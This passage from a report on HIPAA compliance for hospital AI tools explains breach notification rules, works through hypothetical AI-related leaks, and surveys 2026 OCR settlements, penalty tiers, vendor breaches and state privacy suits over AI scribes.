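The hospital can test the whole arrangement before it connects the agent to real charts. It could fill a copy of the record system with invented patients, including several with the same surname, then run 200 referrals and compare the charts the agent opened with the 200 it needed. The test should include users with different roles, and some who claim an approval they don't have.

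## Responding to a leak, and what enforcement has reached

Even a hospital that limits what its models and agents can access will sometimes find that PHI has gone to the wrong place. It then has to decide, often before it knows all the facts, whether it must notify the patients and the government.

### When a disclosure is a breach

Under 45 CFR 164.402, a breach is an acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit and that compromises the security or privacy of the information. HIPAA presumes that every impermissible use or disclosure is a breach. To rebut the presumption, the hospital must show a low probability that the PHI was compromised, based on a risk assessment that covers at least four factors:

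- what the PHI contains, including the kinds of identifier and how easily someone could re-identify the patient
- who used the PHI or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the hospital has reduced the risk

The regulation gives the factors no weights. A hospital can also skip the assessment and simply notify the patients.

The definition excludes some harmless mistakes. A nurse who opens the wrong chart in good faith while doing her job has not caused a breach, and neither has a doctor who accidentally sends a result to a colleague who is also authorized to see PHI, as long as nobody then misuses the information. A disclosure is also excluded if the hospital believes in good faith that the recipient could not have kept the information.

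A leak requires notice to patients only if the PHI was unsecured. A stolen backup that the thief cannot decrypt does not require notice. But if an intruder logs in with an administrator's password and the system decrypts the prompts, disk encryption does not remove the notice requirement.

### Who notifies whom

| Who gives notice | To whom | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Business associate | The covered entity it works for | 60 days after discovery |
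| Covered entity | Each affected patient | 60 days after discovery |
| Covered entity | HHS, if the breach affects 500 or more people | At the same time as the patients |
| Covered entity | HHS, if it affects fewer than 500 | 60 days after the end of the calendar year |
| Covered entity | News media, if it affects more than 500 residents of one state | 60 days after discovery |

Except for the yearly report of small breaches, these deadlines are outer limits, and the organization must act without unreasonable delay. A breach counts as discovered on the first day the organization knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Crowell & Moring's *Delayed Notification of Cyberattacks May Trigger HIPAA Breach Notification Rule* (2026) stresses that the 60-day period keeps running during a forensic investigation. The law firm advises organizations to give notice by day 60 and add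 facts later.

The delays can add up when several companies handle a prompt. If a model developer discovers a breach, it tells the startup that hired it, the startup tells the hospital, and the hospital tells the patients. If each takes its full 60 days, the patients hear about the breach after 180 days. The hospital has less time if the vendor is its agent under the common law of agency, because the vendor's discovery counts as the hospital's own. If such a vendor discovers a breach on March 1 and reports it on April 30, the hospital must notify patients that same day. With an independent vendor, it would have until June 29. A hospital can avoid much of this delay if its BAA requires notice within, say, five days instead of "promptly".

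State deadlines can be shorter. California gives licensed hospitals and clinics 15 business days to notify patients and the state health department.

### Three leaks

The resident who pasted a discharge note into a public chatbot gave PHI to a company with no BAA. If the note included the patient's name and an HIV diagnosis, the first two factors clearly favor notice. The company's servers acquired the text, even if none of its employees read it. Deleting the chat reduces the risk, but the hospital can't check that the company has deleted its copy. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. The exclusion for information the recipient could not keep does not fit a service that saves chats by default. The hospital should probably notify the patient. Its argument against notice would be stronger if the resident had removed everything except the dates of care and the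 company confirmed the deletion in writing.

The resident's knowledge of the breach does not start the notification period, because the regulation excludes what the person who committed the breach knows. If a supervisor learned of the breach on November 3, 2026, the hospital would have to notify the patient by January 2, 2027, and report the breach to HHS by March 1.

Suppose a vendor leaves the hypothetical hospital's 30-day log open to the internet for six days. The log holds 60,000 requests about 15,000 patients, and the hospital's obligations depend mostly on whether anyone viewed those requests. Complete access records might show that one security researcher opened 20 requests, reported the problem and deleted the copies. The hospital could then reasonably argue that the other patients' PHI was not compromised. If the vendor kept no access records, the hospital would have little evidence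 to rebut the presumption of a breach, and it would have to notify all 15,000 patients, HHS and probably the local media. OCR can also pursue the vendor. Hall Benefits Law's *HHS Settlement Follows Business Associate Breach Exposing 4,304 Individuals' EPHI* (2025) describes OCR's settlement with a wellness company that had exposed its clients' electronic PHI online.

The hardest case is a fine-tuned model that puts a passage from Mrs. Alvarez's chart into another patient's discharge summary. If a doctor notices the passage and deletes it, the hospital can probably rely on the exclusions for good-faith mistakes among authorized staff. If the doctor misses it and the other patient reads the summary at home, the hospital has disclosed PHI to an outsider and must presume a breach. Even if the hospital gets the summary back, the other patient will still know what it said about Mrs. Alvarez.

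The hospital also has to find out whether the model has done this before, because switching it off prevents only further disclosures. The hospital can search stored outputs for passages that match other patients' charts.

Suppose the hospital has published the weights, and its own tests then recover identifiable passages about 300 patients. It cannot know what other people have extracted from their copies. If the weights are PHI, publishing them was the impermissible disclosure, and the hospital would have to presume a breach for at least those 300 patients. If they are not, HIPAA might require notice only when someone extracts a passage, which the hospital may never learn about. While it remains unsettled whether weights are PHI, notifying the 300 patients would be the safer choice.

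### OCR's cases in 2026

According to the HIPAA Journal's *Azul Vision Settles HIPAA Right of Access Case for $50,000*, the settlement, announced in August, was OCR's ninth financial penalty of the year. The table lists those nine penalties and the October settlement with Lehigh Valley Health Network.

| Announced | Organization | Paid | What happened | OCR's main findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
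| February | Top of the World Ranch, an addiction treatment center | $103,000 | Phishing gave an outsider access to a staff email account | No adequate risk analysis |
| March | MMG Fusion, a software company | $10,000 | An intruder took data on about 15 million people | No adequate risk analysis; did not notify its covered entities |
| April | Axia Women's Health | $320,000 | Ransomware | No adequate risk analysis |
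| April | Assured Imaging | $375,000 | Ransomware | No adequate risk analysis; late notice to patients |
| April | Consociate Health, a benefits administrator | $225,000 | Phishing, then ransomware | No adequate risk analysis |
| April | Star Group's health plan | $245,000 | Ransomware and data theft | No adequate risk analysis |
| June | Spencer Gifts' health plans | $450,000 | Ransomware | No adequate risk analysis or policies |
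| July | OSF HealthCare | $552,250 | Ransomware and data theft | No adequate risk analysis; late notice to patients and HHS |
| August | Azul Vision, an eye care provider | $50,000 | A patient waited almost two years for her records | Late access; no leak |
| October | Lehigh Valley Health Network | $800,000 | Ransomware and data theft | No adequate risk analysis or activity review; late notice to patients and HHS |

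OCR alleged that nine of the ten organizations had failed to analyze their risks adequately. The organizations settled, which is why OCR calls the findings "potential" violations. The findings also depend little on the size of the breach. HHS (2026) reported that the treatment center's breach affected 1,980 patients, yet the center paid ten times as much as MMG Fusion.

MMG paid about one cent for every 15 people. HHS (2026) explained that OCR had considered the company's financial condition. OCR also imposed three years of monitoring and required MMG to notify the affected covered entities as far as possible, more than five years after the intrusion. The case matters to hospitals that use young AI companies because a vendor with little money may be unable to pay much after a breach. A liability clause in its contract is worth only as much as the vendor's assets and insurance.

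Four of the ten cases involved late or missing breach notices. HHS reported that OSF discovered the ransomware in April 2021 and filed its breach report in October. Lehigh Valley's delay was shorter. According to *Ransomware Fallout* (Fisher, 2026), Lehigh Valley discovered the attack in February 2023 and reported it on May 15, at least 76 days later. Fisher notes that OCR has not often faulted organizations for late notice and that much longer delays are common. A hospital that waits for a vendor to finish investigating a leaked prompt log could easily take as long.

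The Spencer Gifts case shows that HIPAA also applies to a retailer's employee health plans. According to HHS, the plans discovered the attack after employees complained that they could not connect to the company's private network. The encrypted servers held the PHI of 10,023 people. An employer that runs a benefits chatbot on the same network as its health plan's records therefore needs to include the chatbot in the plan's risk analysis.

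Azul Vision's case concerned the right of access. HHS (2026) reported that a patient asked for her records in January 2023 and received them in January 2025. An AI product can cause the same violation without a leak, for example by storing visit notes in a system that the hospital's records office cannot search.

### The penalty tiers

If OCR and an organization don't settle, OCR can impose a civil penalty that depends on how much the organization was at fault. eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table* is the official list of amounts, which HHS last raised on January 28, 2026, through its *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026). Verisk, an insurance data company, reports that the White House budget office has canceled the 2026 inflation adjustment, so these amounts remain current.

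| Level of fault | Penalty per violation | Yearly cap in the regulation | Yearly cap OCR applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and could not have known with reasonable diligence | $145 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | About $36,500 |
| Reasonable cause, without willful neglect | $1,461 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | About $146,000 |
| Willful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | About $365,000 |
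| Willful neglect, not corrected in time | $73,011 to $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 |

The last column reflects a 2019 notice. McDermott Will & Emery's *OCR Corrects Misinterpretation of HIPAA Annual Penalty Limits* explains that Congress had set a different yearly limit for each tier, but OCR had been applying the highest limit to all of them. OCR promised to apply the separate limits as a matter of discretion and to change the regulation later. The HIPAA Journal reports that HHS has not rescinded the notice, but OCR could drop a policy like this more easily than a regulation.

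Each cap covers violations of the same provision in one calendar year. A continuing violation counts as a new violation each day, so a hospital that goes a full year without a required risk analysis commits 365 violations. At the second tier's minimum of $1,461 each, the penalty would be $533,265, but the cap in the 2019 notice limits it to about $146,000. The total could be several times higher if the failure lasted four years or OCR found violations of several provisions.

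Willful neglect means an intentional failure to comply or reckless indifference to the duty to comply. A hospital that had banned public chatbots, trained its staff and offered them a covered alternative would probably not be found willfully neglectful if one resident broke the rules. A hospital would be in a much worse position if its own survey had shown that half of its residents were pasting notes into personal accounts and it had done nothing.

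### No case about a language model

None of the ten cases was about a language model, and OCR has not announced an earlier case that was. This is weak evidence that hospitals' AI tools comply with HIPAA, mainly because OCR's cases take so long. Among the ten, the time from the first report or complaint to the settlement ranged from about three years to almost six. Assured Imaging, for example, disclosed its infected server in May 2020 (HHS, 2026), and the settlement came in April 2026. At the pace of these ten cases, a leak reported in mid-2024 would lead to a settlement between 2027 and 2030.

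OCR also learns of most violations from breach reports and complaints. If a doctor pastes a note into a personal account and tells nobody, neither the hospital nor the patient is likely to report it. The number of settlements is a poor measure of the number of violations, because *Record Access Remains an Issue* (Fisher, 2026) notes that OCR's pace had slowed significantly over the previous year and a half.

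According to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026), OCR's director, Stannard, told the conference in April that the Security Rule applies to AI as it does to any other technology. OCR named data leakage, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and exposure of PHI without a BAA as key risks. It also plans to extend its risk analysis initiative to organizations that identify risks but have no detailed plan to manage them. The extended initiative could reach a hospital that lists its chart summarizer as high risk in January and still has no plan for it in December.

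OCR could therefore penalize a hospital for an AI leak simply by finding that the hospital left the tool out of its risk analysis. A settlement on that basis would not resolve whether weights are PHI or whether a vendor may train on prompts. Settlements also contain little legal reasoning. In its agreement with OSF, HHS did not concede that OSF had complied, and both sides settled to avoid the uncertainty and expense of formal proceedings.

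### Incidents involving AI and transcription vendors

The best-known breach at an AI vendor involved an ordinary database at Serviceaide, which sells AI software that handles support requests for organizations such as Catholic Health, a hospital system in Buffalo, New York. According to Serviceaide's breach notice, the database held Catholic Health patient information and was open to the internet from September 19 to November 5, 2024. The breach affected 483,126 people, and the data included names, Social Security numbers, diagnoses, prescriptions and some passwords. Serviceaide found no evidence that anyone had copied the data but could not rule it out, and HIPAA's presumption requires notice in that situation.

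Serviceaide discovered the exposure on November 15, 2024, and reported it to HHS on May 9, 2025, almost six months later. The federal Breach Notification Rule and Security Rule bind Serviceaide directly because it is a business associate. Patients filed proposed class actions in 2025. None of OCR's ten settlements involves Serviceaide or Catholic Health, though OCR usually takes longer than this to reach a settlement.

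State attorneys general can also enforce HIPAA, under a power Congress gave them in 2009, and they often add claims under state law. In October 2026, Boston Children's Health Physicians and its security vendor, XTIUM, agreed to pay New York $2.1 million and Connecticut $540,000 over a 2024 breach, according to *Pediatric health network, vendor to pay New York $2.1 million* (2026). The breach exposed the records of about 825,000 New Yorkers. The combined $2.64 million is close to the $3.13 million that OCR obtained from all ten of its cases.

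Another state settlement is a closer parallel to AI scribes, the tools that record a visit and draft the note. Smalley (2026), in *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack*, reports that the medical transcription business of the Perry Johnson Companies and related subsidiaries agreed in November to pay $300,000 over a breach that affected more than 13 million people. The companies will owe another $9.7 million if they fail to make the promised security changes. Hackers used an employee's credentials to get in, with no second login step required, and found unencrypted patient files. The company's software recorded their activity but did not alert the security team, so the theft continued for two months, until the hackers told the company. An AI scribe company holds the same kind of data and could fail in the same way.

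Texas has settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, over a language model product, but the case concerned accuracy claims rather than privacy. Pieces sold at least four large Texas hospitals software that summarizes patients' charts. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals, in violation of the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. For five years, it must explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure it advertises, and tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

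The definition matters because a rate of "severe" errors can't be compared with a count of all unsupported statements, such as Stanford's for ChatEHR. The legal theory also extends beyond accuracy. A vendor could face a similar claim if it advertises that it never stores prompts while its error-tracking tool keeps thousands of them.

### Why patients sue under state law

HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, and OCR's settlement money doesn't go to them. Congress told HHS in 2009 to create a way to share penalties with the people harmed, but in 2022 HHS was still asking for comments on how to do it. Patients who want compensation therefore rely on state law, sometimes with indirect help from HIPAA. In *Byrne v. Avery Center* (2014), Connecticut's highest court allowed a patient to use HIPAA's rules as evidence of how carefully a clinic should have handled her records.

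Settlements with patients can be far larger than the amounts OCR collects. After the attack on Lehigh Valley, the hackers published clinical photographs of patients online. Fisher recounts that the patients accused the network of failing to secure their data and of allowing the photographs to be published by not paying the ransom. They settled in 2024 for $65 million, about 80 times what the network later paid OCR.

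Most leaks cause less obvious harm, and a patient may struggle to prove any financial loss, as Dinerstein did in his case against Google. Some state wiretap and medical confidentiality laws avoid this problem by setting fixed damages. California's Invasion of Privacy Act bars recording a confidential conversation unless everyone in it consents. A person recorded without consent can claim $5,000 per violation without proving a loss. A hospital that recorded 10,000 visits without valid consent could owe as much as $50 million.

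That law is central to *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, a proposed class action filed in San Diego Superior Court in November 2025. The plaintiff alleges that Sharp used an AI scribe to record his appointment that July without asking him, and that his chart nevertheless said he had consented. He also alleges that sending the recording to an outside vendor violated California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act. These are allegations, and a hospital following the case should check the docket for any ruling on consent or on whether the patients can sue as a class.

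HIPAA would not necessarily help the plaintiff even if he could sue under it, because it allows a hospital to send a visit recording to a business associate for treatment without the patient's authorization. A claim under California's recording law depends on whether the patient agreed to the recording, so even a flawless business associate agreement is no defense to it.

The BAA can still affect a wiretap suit against the vendor. Defendants often argue that a transcription vendor is a tool of the business that hired it, like a tape recorder, and not a third party listening in. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California let a suit continue over Google software that transcribed customer service calls, because Google allegedly had the ability to use the calls to improve its own AI models. Courts in California disagree about whether that ability is enough. If it is, a clause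 that lets an AI scribe company train on recordings could make the company an eavesdropper, even if it never trains on them.

Federal wiretap law is usually less helpful to patients, because it allows a recording if one participant consents, and the doctor is a participant. That consent does not make the recording legal if its purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Some patients argue that this exception applies when a hospital intercepts their data in order to disclose it in violation of HIPAA, and courts have split.

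California's medical confidentiality law also lets patients recover $1,000 each when a provider negligently releases their medical information, but the courts have limited it. In *Sutter Health v. Superior Court* (2014), a thief had stolen a computer with the records of about four million patients, which could have meant $4 billion in damages. The appeals court dismissed the claims because the patients had not alleged that anyone actually viewed their records. If a prompt log is exposed, both the lawsuit and the HIPAA breach assessment could therefore depend on the vendor's access records.

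A hospital can prevent the dispute in the Sharp case fairly easily. Staff can ask each patient before the recording starts, and the software can stay off until they enter the answer. The note should record what the patient said, and no template should fill in consent automatically.
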